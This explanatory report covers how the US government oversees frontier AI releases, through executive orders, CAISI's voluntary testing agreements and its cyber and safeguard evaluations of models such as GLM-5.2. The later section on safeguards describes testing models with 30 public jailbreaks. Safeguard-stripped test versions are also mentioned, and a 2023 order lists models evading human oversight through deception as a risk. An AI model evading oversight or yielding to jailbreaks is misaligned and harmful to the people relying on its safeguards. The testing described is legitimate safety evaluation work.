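# How the US federal government oversees frontier AI releases through testing agreements and executive orders

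## Which federal bodies oversee frontier AI models, and what powers do they have?

The US federal government oversees the release of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models largely through voluntary testing agreements with the companies that build them. No federal law requires a developer to submit a model for testing or obtain approval before release. Officials also rely on presidential orders that divide tasks among agencies, and on older statutes about defence production, emergencies and exports that Congress passed with other technologies in mind.

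A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because this group changes as the technology improves, officials need a rule for deciding which models their policies cover. President Joe Biden's administration started with the amount of computation used to train a model. President Donald Trump's administration looks at how well a model can attack computer systems, and keeps the threshold classified.

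Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model by an outside body before its developer releases it. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and search for flaws, often together with the developer. Testers may check what the model can do, such as whether it can find and exploit an unknown weakness in a bank's software. They may also check how well its safeguards hold, meaning the training and filters meant to stop a released model from helping with dangerous tasks. A model can have both a dangerous ability and strong safeguards, and testers learn little about one by evaluating the other. The developer usually describes both in a system card, a report published with the model that also covers its risks and tests.

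### What an executive order can and cannot do

No statute governs the release of models, so presidents have acted mainly by executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute gives the president a general power to issue such orders, though everyone accepts that the power exists. An order has legal force only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on powers Congress has delegated. Orders on domestic matters seldom rest on the Constitution alone.

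Presidents can still do a good deal within those limits, mainly by telling agencies how to use their existing authority. For example, Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The order itself did not require developers to report anything. That requirement would have to come from a commission rule authorized by statute.

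The president can also use powers granted directly by Congress. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, authorises the president to put defence contracts ahead of other orders and to allocate materials for national defence. In April 2020 Trump invoked it to keep meat and poultry processors running during the Covid-19 pandemic.

A president cannot create a new legal duty without legal authority. In the leading case, President Harry Truman ordered the secretary of commerce in 1952 to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court struck down the order because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it. Courts still use the scale Justice Robert Jackson set out in that case, in which presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president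 acts against the will of Congress.

An order that barred companies from releasing a model without a federal licence, and cited no statute, would rank low on that scale. Government lawyers could argue that the president has the power to issue it because a model able to break into critical systems is a matter of national defence. The steel case weakens that argument, since the Court refused to extend the commander in chief's military power to domestic industry even in wartime. Long practice that Congress tolerates can also strengthen a president's claim, as it once did for orders setting aside public land, but there is no comparable practice of licensing the domestic release of software. A licensing scheme would therefore need either a new act of Congress or a convincing argument that an existing one authorises it.

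Companies that object to an executive order can use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies must behave, to challenge in court what an agency does to carry out the order, but not the president's own action. A later president can revoke the order, and Congress can cancel its effect if the order rests on power that Congress delegated.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up the current voluntary review of models with strong cyber capabilities. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine therefore found that it places no formal obligations on AI developers.

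### Who does what

| Body | Work on frontier models | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Makes testing agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations | None to compel access or delay a release |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Assesses cyber capabilities in secret; its director decides which models pass the classified threshold | None under the 2026 order, which leaves participation voluntary |
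| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security | Defends civilian federal networks and helps infrastructure operators obtain defensive tools | None under the order; its directives bind civilian federal agencies |
| Treasury Department | Leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and helps to design the voluntary review | None under the order |
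| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department | Administers export controls on goods, software and technology | Can require a licence for exports, including access by foreign nationals |
| National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, in the White House | Advise the president and coordinate the agencies | None of their own |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the closest working relationship with developers. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took the CAISI name in June 2025. It changed its name again in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces that campaign from an offhand remark in July 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation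 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page uses the newest name and lists duties almost identical to those of June 2025.

NIST, the parent body, is a measurement and standards agency, not a regulator. Congress has legislated on AI through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 (House Science, Space, and Technology Committee hearing paper, 2026). The act supports research and voluntary standards but does not give NIST the power to block products.

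CAISI has a smaller role in the 2026 order than its experience would suggest. Treasury, the NSA and CISA are in charge of the review process, and they must consult several other bodies, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. Davis Wright Tremaine still expects CAISI to matter in practice, because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. Unlike CAISI, the NSA can judge a model against classified knowledge of how real attacks work. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 enlisted the NSA's AI Security Center to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI.

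The Treasury plays a prominent role even though its secretary, Scott Bessent, does not directly oversee AI testing. Amazon dealt with Bessent when it raised safety concerns about the developer Anthropic, as Axios reported in *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Bessent had also worried about what Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, could do to the financial sector. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took those worries seriously and helped to reopen communication. Access to the president and the trust of banks seem to have mattered at least as much here as any formal duty.

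The National Security Council, the White House body for security policy, would be a natural coordinator, but Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that the 2026 order gives it no role. The order does name the national security adviser as someone for CISA to consult on its directives. Vice President JD Vance had no formal task either, but he joined Bessent in April 2026 in questioning technology executives about the security of their models.

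In October 2026 Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, in a social media post. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and reports to Trump and Wiles. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) lists three co-leaders: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and Bessent as members too. Because a social media post cannot expand anyone's legal powers, the members have only the authority of their own offices.

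Of the bodies in the table, BIS has the strongest legal power over developers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can require a licence before a company sends controlled software or technology abroad, or shares controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States. Violations carry civil and criminal penalties. Congress designed this power to govern who abroad obtains a technology, and it does not cover a purely domestic release. But a frontier developer has customers abroad and employs foreign nationals, so restricting foreign access can disrupt the whole product. The government used export controls this way once, in June 2026, against models that Anthropic had already released.

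The government can also influence developers as a customer. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, recounts how Anthropic insisted in February 2026 that the Defense Department not use its Claude models to govern autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk", which in effect barred it from federal contracts, and the dispute went to court. The June memorandum has since allowed the government to end contracts with suppliers whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with administration policy. The threat of losing federal business can put heavy pressure on a developer, but these contracting powers don't give any agency authority over what the company releases to everyone else.

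### From voluntary commitments to CAISI, 2023–2025

Federal involvement in testing began in July 2023, when the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies agreed to test the security of their models internally and externally before release and to share information about risks. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and each company decided for itself how much testing was enough.

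Biden went further on 30 October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order introduced the "dual-use foundation model", a broadly trained, general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

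- making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer included safeguards against those uses. This was sensible because users sometimes get around safeguards, and someone who steals the model can try to remove them.

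The definition depended on abilities that nobody could measure with confidence before training a model. The order therefore set a cruder test for use until the secretary of commerce could define technical conditions. The reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. It also covered any tightly networked group of machines in one data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running at that maximum, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10^26 threshold.

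Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights (the parameters that make up the model) and how they protected both from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done in response. The order required only reporting, so companies did not need government approval to release a model. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, they had to share only the results of tests they had chosen to run.

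The reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act for its legal basis. A separate part of the order called for rules requiring cloud computing providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. For those rules, Biden relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in 2015. Neither statute mentions AI models. It was debatable whether an act about defence production could support a standing duty to report on commercial software, and no court settled the question before the order was revoked.

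The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute inside NIST the same autumn, to do the kind of work the 2023 order called for. The order gave the secretary of commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming and start work on ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities. Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, loosely credits the order itself with establishing the institute. In 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release.

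On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which Biden had signed less than fifteen months earlier. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to terminate the measures Biden had adopted to regulate advanced AI. This ended the reporting duty, the only federal rule that had required frontier developers to disclose their training runs and test results. The institute survived because it was an office within a permanent agency, and its agreements depended on the consent of two companies rather than on the cancelled order.

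On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The new name dropped the word "safety", and the new mission was more nationalist. CAISI was to evaluate adversaries' AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology by foreign governments.

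The Department of Commerce kept the centre within NIST as industry's main point of contact for testing, and told it to continue making voluntary agreements and leading unclassified evaluations. But the department also narrowed the centre's work by telling it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The statement did not mention models that deceive their overseers, which Biden's order had listed alongside weapons and cyberattacks, though its wording could still cover them. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety, in the sense of building human values into models, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattack.

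Observers disagreed at the time about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported the view of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the institute's core mission continued under a new name. According to Axios, others had expected a shift from safety to acceleration. CAISI's later work mostly supports the advocacy group's view, since CAISI kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

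The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI more to do, even though it treated AI as a race with China and called for dismantling regulatory barriers. By December, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* counted seventeen tasks for the centre under the plan, from research on AI security to comparing foreign models with American ones. The page also confirmed that leading companies were still voluntarily bringing CAISI their most capable models for evaluation before deployment. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in place after the centre's name changed, and CAISI later renegotiated both to fit Lutnick's directives and the action plan.

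## What do the testing agreements commit companies and the government to?

Five developers have voluntary testing agreements with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Neither NIST nor the companies appear to have published the texts. Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from two short NIST announcements, and the rest from company blog posts and press reports.

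### From two companies to five

The first two agreements, announced on 29 August 2024, are memoranda of understanding, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They gave the institute access to models and provided for joint research on how to evaluate a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

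The August agreements gave the US institute direct access to the models. Before that, it had relied partly on the UK institute. In a June 2024 blog post quoted by MeriTalk, Anthropic said the UK institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the US institute under a separate memorandum between the two.

FedScoop judged that the new agreements also went further than the voluntary commitments sixteen companies had by then made to the Biden White House, because they let the government review models itself. The agreements became much more important in January 2025, when Trump cancelled the reporting requirement Biden had imposed, because the institute then had no other formal way to access unreleased American models.

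The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were later renegotiated, but NIST's 5 May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, does not list or date the changes. They presumably came after the AI Action Plan, which they were meant to reflect. A spokesperson told Axios that the two partnerships "reflect updated MOUs", so the agreements are apparently still memoranda of understanding.

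The two announcements suggest that the government's aims for testing have shifted toward national security. In 2024 NIST wrote about safety research across "a range of risk areas". In 2026 it wrote about national security, testing in classified settings and a clear understanding within government of "the state of international AI competition", and it did not mention the UK institute. Companies can still work with both governments. *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announces Microsoft's agreements with CAISI and with the British body, which is now called the AI Security Institute. The British agreement includes research on how conversational AI affects people in sensitive situations. Microsoft listed nothing similar for CAISI, which fits the narrower mission that Lutnick gave the centre.

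NIST also said in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total seems to include evaluations done after release, so probably not all of them were pre-deployment tests.

### Who has not signed

In late June 2026 Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement. Quartz (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that officials were pressing the company to join the other five. Meta spokesperson Francis Brennan said, "we hope to sign the agreement soon." Neither Meta nor CAISI seems to have announced a signing since. There is no sign of an agreement with Amazon or the chipmaker Nvidia either.

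Meta has joined two other voluntary arrangements that are easy to confuse with a testing agreement. One is the August framework, the review process set up under Executive Order 14409. Fortune (2026) named Meta and Nvidia among the companies that attended the White House meeting on the framework and agreed to it. The government may therefore be able to examine Meta's models through the framework even if Meta never signs a testing agreement with CAISI. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders cannot tell how far it overlaps with CAISI's testing agreements.

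The other is the September accord, a voluntary safety pact that technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the signatories accepted in December. These concern the companies' own safety teams, external auditors, internal controls and board reviews, and none of them gives CAISI access to a model.

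| Company | Testing agreement with CAISI | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2024, later renegotiated | Signed |
| Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Announced May 2026 | Google signed |
| Microsoft | Announced May 2026 | Did not sign |
| xAI | Announced May 2026 | SpaceX, also run by Elon Musk, signed |
| Meta | None announced | Signed |
| Nvidia | None announced | Signed |
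| Amazon | None announced | Did not sign |

Meta used to let anyone download its best models, the Llama series, so CAISI could test them after release without Meta's help. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, which outsiders can use only through its own services. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026) suggested that this change made Meta a natural target for a government seeking early access.

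### What the published terms cover

NIST said in both announcements that the agreements give the government access to models before and after release. Testing before release gives a developer time to fix a problem before the public can exploit it. Testing after release is useful because developers keep updating their models and connecting them to new tools, and users find new ways around safeguards.

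When NIST described the agreements in 2024, it referred to "major new models" without explaining who decides whether a model is major. It is unclear whether an agreement would cover a modest update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. NIST also wrote that the agreements "enable" evaluation, which is weaker than a promise to hand over every model, and it gave no minimum period for testing. The 30-day access period often cited in press coverage comes from Executive Order 14409, not from these agreements.

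In practice, access can start well before a model is finished. Anthropic said in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that both institutes had received its systems at various stages of development. But this is one company's account of what it chose to do, and NIST has not listed access during development as a general term of the agreements.

**Models with reduced safeguards.** NIST said in May 2026 that developers "frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards". Testers want these versions because they can learn little about a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject if it refuses to discuss it. NIST did not say that the agreements require this practice, so a developer that provided only the public version might still be complying with its agreement.

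The most detailed public account of this kind of access concerns the British institute. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI let UK testers use "helpful-only" versions of its models, which it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for misuse. OpenAI may have given CAISI similar access, but the firm's summary of CAISI's work does not include it.

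According to NIST, the 2026 agreements "support testing in classified environments". This would let officials use secret knowledge, for example about weapons design or foreign hacking methods, to judge whether a model's answers are dangerous. NIST has not said which agency runs these tests or how often. Secrecy could limit what the developer learns, since officials may be unable to explain a worrying result to engineers who lack security clearances.

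NIST said evaluators "from across government" may take part in the tests, and that they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. CAISI convenes this group of experts from several agencies. A developer that signs with CAISI should therefore expect people outside the Commerce Department to see its model or the test results. NIST has not said which agencies can take part in a particular test or whether the developer can object.

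In 2024 the institute said only that it planned to give developers feedback on possible safety improvements. The 2026 announcement refers to "driving voluntary product improvements", which suggests that developers remain free to reject CAISI's advice. NIST has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic made concrete security improvements after CAISI's evaluations. This shows that companies sometimes act on the feedback, but not what happens when they disagree with it.

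Both NIST announcements mention joint research, which Microsoft has described most fully. Microsoft and NIST plan to improve methods for adversarial assessment, or deliberately probing a system for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse. They will develop shared datasets, testing frameworks and workflows so that other evaluators can reproduce results. The work also builds on tools that Microsoft's red team made for detecting compromised models. Under an agreement, a company can therefore help design tests that CAISI may later use on its models and those of its competitors.

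**Confidentiality.** NIST has not described any confidentiality terms, although a developer probably wouldn't hand over an unreleased model without some. The company wants to protect its model, and the government wants to protect its test questions, because a developer that saw them could train a model to pass. CAISI is looking for technical ways to protect both. In March 2026 it began a project with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing on data that its owner wants to keep private. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous testing even when the model, the data or the test must remain confidential.

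Some information about the tests is public despite confidentiality. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarizes joint US and UK tests of the model, which OpenAI released in December 2024. But CAISI seems to decide case by case whether to publish. The Congressional Research Service found that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

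### Legal form and the freedom to leave

A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do without creating duties a court would enforce. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the 2024 memoranda as "non-legally binding". That is probably right, but it is a journalist's description, and NIST did not say so in its announcement. The name "memorandum" does not settle the question either, because a memorandum can combine loose promises of cooperation with a strict confidentiality clause. Only the text would show whether these do.

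Officials and companies consistently call the agreements voluntary. A Commerce Department spokesman used the word in June 2026, as did OpenAI in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). "Voluntary" means that a company can decline to sign, but a company that signs may still have obligations, since people also enter binding contracts voluntarily.

The legal form of the three newer agreements is less clear, because NIST called them simply "agreements". CAISI uses more formal instruments for some of its work, such as its cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined. Congress created this type of contract so that federal laboratories could do research with outside partners, and the statute behind it protects a partner's trade secrets from disclosure. A memorandum does not provide that protection, although other federal laws on trade secrets still apply.

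Neither side has disclosed an exit clause. A company could probably leave by declining to provide its next model, because CAISI has no power to compel access. A developer can also work closely with a government tester and still withhold a particular model, as Anthropic did in Britain. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company did not give Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute before release, although the institute had tested Anthropic's earlier systems. Anthropic's arrangement with the UK may differ from its US one, and there is no public report of a company withholding a model from CAISI in the same way.

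The government can also change its approach, as it did when it renegotiated the 2024 agreements. NIST has not announced any commitment to test every model it receives, finish by a certain date or tell the developer everything it finds. Most of the published terms describe what the government may do rather than what it must do for the company.

Nothing public suggests that an agreement lets CAISI delay or block a release. NIST has not announced a minimum score for models, a duty to fix problems that testers find, or a penalty for releasing a model anyway. A company could have privately promised to wait for CAISI's results before a release. But if the memoranda are non-binding, the government could not enforce that promise in court and would have to rely on persuasion or a separate legal power such as export controls.

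### Why companies sign, and what they risk

The reason companies give most often is access to expertise they cannot get elsewhere. Microsoft says that testing for national security risks depends on knowledge "uniquely held" by CAISI, its British counterpart and the agencies they work with. Anthropic similarly cites the government's experience in cybersecurity and intelligence. The argument is convincing for some risks, such as weapons, because a private company cannot easily find out whether a model's advice on building one would work, and trying could be illegal. The argument is weaker for ordinary software security, where large developers have strong teams of their own.

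Outside testers can give companies useful early warning of security flaws. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI benefited because it received free security work and avoided a possible attack on its customers.

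Goodwill probably matters a great deal too, though it is harder to measure. OpenAI wants the federal government to lead testing of the most advanced systems, with a stronger CAISI, as part of a single national safety regime. Several states have passed their own laws on frontier AI, and a company that would rather deal with one federal tester has good reason to help that tester succeed. A company that refuses also attracts attention, as Meta did when officials began emailing it. The Next Web called the invitation to submit models "the softer end of a spectrum" because the government had just forced Anthropic to restrict two models it had already released.

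The first risk is that details of a model could leak. A developer may have spent billions of dollars on a model's design, and The Next Web suggests that a company investing as heavily as Meta has reasons to keep its newest designs to itself. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about models reviewed under Executive Order 14409 could make federal systems a target for attackers. It also expects companies that take part in those reviews to face more probing questions about their models' architecture and training data. The same concerns apply to CAISI's tests, perhaps more strongly when a developer supplies a version without safeguards, because a thief who obtained it would not need to get around them.

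Testing could also delay a launch, though this is a smaller risk on paper because a company can release its model whenever it likes. If testers report a serious problem a few days before a planned launch, the company has to choose between postponing it and releasing a model that officials have warned about. If it releases the model and something goes wrong, the warning could become evidence in a lawsuit or a congressional hearing. A company that had never asked for the test would be in a better legal position.

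The government might also use the findings against the company directly. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, both belong to the Commerce Department, and NIST has not announced any limit on what CAISI may pass to the bureau. If companies believe that cooperating fully with a test leads to a restriction, they have a reason to provide weaker versions of their models or provide them later. A promise not to share results would ease that fear, but it would defeat part of the purpose of testing, which is to tell the rest of the government about serious dangers.

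Refusing to sign gives a company only limited protection from this. Export controls apply to companies whether or not they have signed, and officials can learn what a model does from its customers, from competitors or by using the model once it is on sale. A developer that doesn't sign mainly delays when the government learns this, and gives up the chance to fix a flaw or dispute a finding before release. That may be why five of the largest developers have signed, and why Meta said it expected to sign even while it was holding out.

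## How does the government test a model, and what has it found?

CAISI tests a model by giving it tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and comparing its results with those of other models. It also checks whether the model refuses dangerous requests. CAISI has published far more about its tests of Chinese models than about its work with American developers. The fullest recent account of its methods is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it on their own machines.

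### Getting access and choosing the risks

CAISI did not need an agreement with Z.ai to test GLM-5.2, because it could download the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It ran the model on cloud servers that it controlled. To check that it had set the model up properly, it reproduced Z.ai's published results on two tests, one in science and one in mathematics. It warned that tests run through Z.ai's online service, which it did not use, might produce different results.

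For comparison, CAISI tested American models through cloud services. To measure what these models could do, it used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards, which work outside the model, for example by screening conversations for signs of misuse. All the models kept their model-level safeguards, the tendency to refuse that they learned in training, so a model that refused part of a task could have scored below its real ability.

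Lutnick's 2025 instructions gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of dangers to test for, but most of CAISI's published results on dangerous abilities concern cyberattacks. These are much easier to test, because a computer can check whether an attack worked on a simulated system without anyone getting hurt, while nobody can safely check whether a model's advice would produce a dangerous virus. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI recorded whether the model answered sensitive biological questions and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were right. The assessment has no results on chemical weapons. Government scientists may go further in classified tests.

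### Setting the tasks

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on two cyber benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One, CTF-Archive-Diamond, is based on 285 difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a system or study a program to find a secret string of text.

The other, ExploitBench, comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The 16 possible achievements range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the percentage of available achievements the model reaches.

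Neither benchmark tests whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. To test this, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes a network of about 20 machines and an attack that takes 32 steps. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

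CAISI keeps some of its benchmarks private because developers can train on public ones, either deliberately or by accidentally collecting them from the web. One private benchmark, PortBench, tests how well a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public software benchmark, while Mythos Preview scored 90%. The gap was much wider on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

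When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, how capable the model looked depended heavily on the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. The gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public tests, since the company may have reported the skills its model was best at.

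### Drawing out what the model can do

A model can score badly because it lacks a skill, or because the testers have not given it the right instructions, tools or time. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show its full ability.

For most tasks that take many steps, CAISI runs the model as an agent. A program called a scaffold lets the model issue a command, see the result and decide what to do next. CAISI uses a standard scaffold and gives every model the same budget, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The budget for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond was one million weighted tokens. Text the model writes counts in full, but text it reads counts for much less. On ExploitBench, each model could send up to 300 messages per task.

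Small changes in these settings can affect the scores. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 mathematics problems without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, the model's scores fell by 5–10%. The prompt consists mostly of instructions for formatting the answer. CAISI also tends to get lower scores on SWE-Bench Verified than other evaluators, which it attributes to differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets.

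Equal budgets make for a fair comparison between models, but they are less useful for finding out what a determined attacker could achieve, because an attacker can spend more, try many prompts and build a scaffold for one task. CAISI's scores are best read as what a model did under reasonable conditions, and a skilled user may get more out of it.

### Working through one result

GLM-5.2's cyber scores show how CAISI uses test results to judge risk. The table gives each model's percentage score and the margin of error CAISI reported.

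| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

The margins are standard errors, so a range of two margins either side of a score gives roughly 95% confidence. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench probably lies between about 19.6 and 23.2. Opus 4.8 scored almost 17 points higher, which is far too large a gap to be chance. Their gap on the puzzles is much less certain, because it is 9 points and the margins are larger. The top model also differs between the two benchmarks. Mythos Preview was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits, while GPT-5.5 did slightly better on the puzzles, by an amount that could be chance.

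These margins cover chance variation within one test set-up, but not the effect of changing the set-up. NIST published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July 2026. Six days later, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, almost three standard errors above the earlier result. Neither publication explains the difference.

To combine results from different benchmarks, CAISI borrows a method from school exams called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

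p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. In May 2026, for example, GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

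CAISI says the method is simple and predicts results well, but it rates a model with a single number. A model that is excellent at attacking browsers and poor at everything else could get the same rating as one that is fairly good at everything. CAISI reduces this problem by calculating a separate rating for cyber tasks.

On that cyber rating, GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. So within about four months, hacking ability close to a leading American model's was available in a form that nobody could monitor or withdraw. This matters for risk even though GLM-5.2 was well behind the best models at the time.

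ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and its patch, so GLM-5.2's score is mainly evidence of the danger to people who are slow to install updates. It provides little evidence of whether the model could find unknown flaws, and the benchmark covers only one piece of software, V8.

### Testing the safeguards

CAISI tests safeguards separately, and for these tests it uses the public versions of American models. It gave each model 30 openly malicious requests, such as for help with sabotage or evading security software. It then repeated the requests using 30 publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safeguards, and reported results for the jailbreak that worked best on each model. It scored both whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, since a model can agree to help without giving useful information.

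GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, where it had to build working exploits over as many as 300 messages. This is probably because the requests in the first test were openly malicious, while the exploit tasks looked like ordinary security research. The second result is probably more worrying, since real attackers don't need to reveal their purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

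CAISI measured only how easily someone could misuse the model by prompting it. People who run an open-weight model themselves can also alter it to remove its refusals, so even a good result would provide limited reassurance. In the comparison with American models, the American models had outside filters and the Chinese models did not, which reflects how people would use each product if they ran the Chinese models at home.

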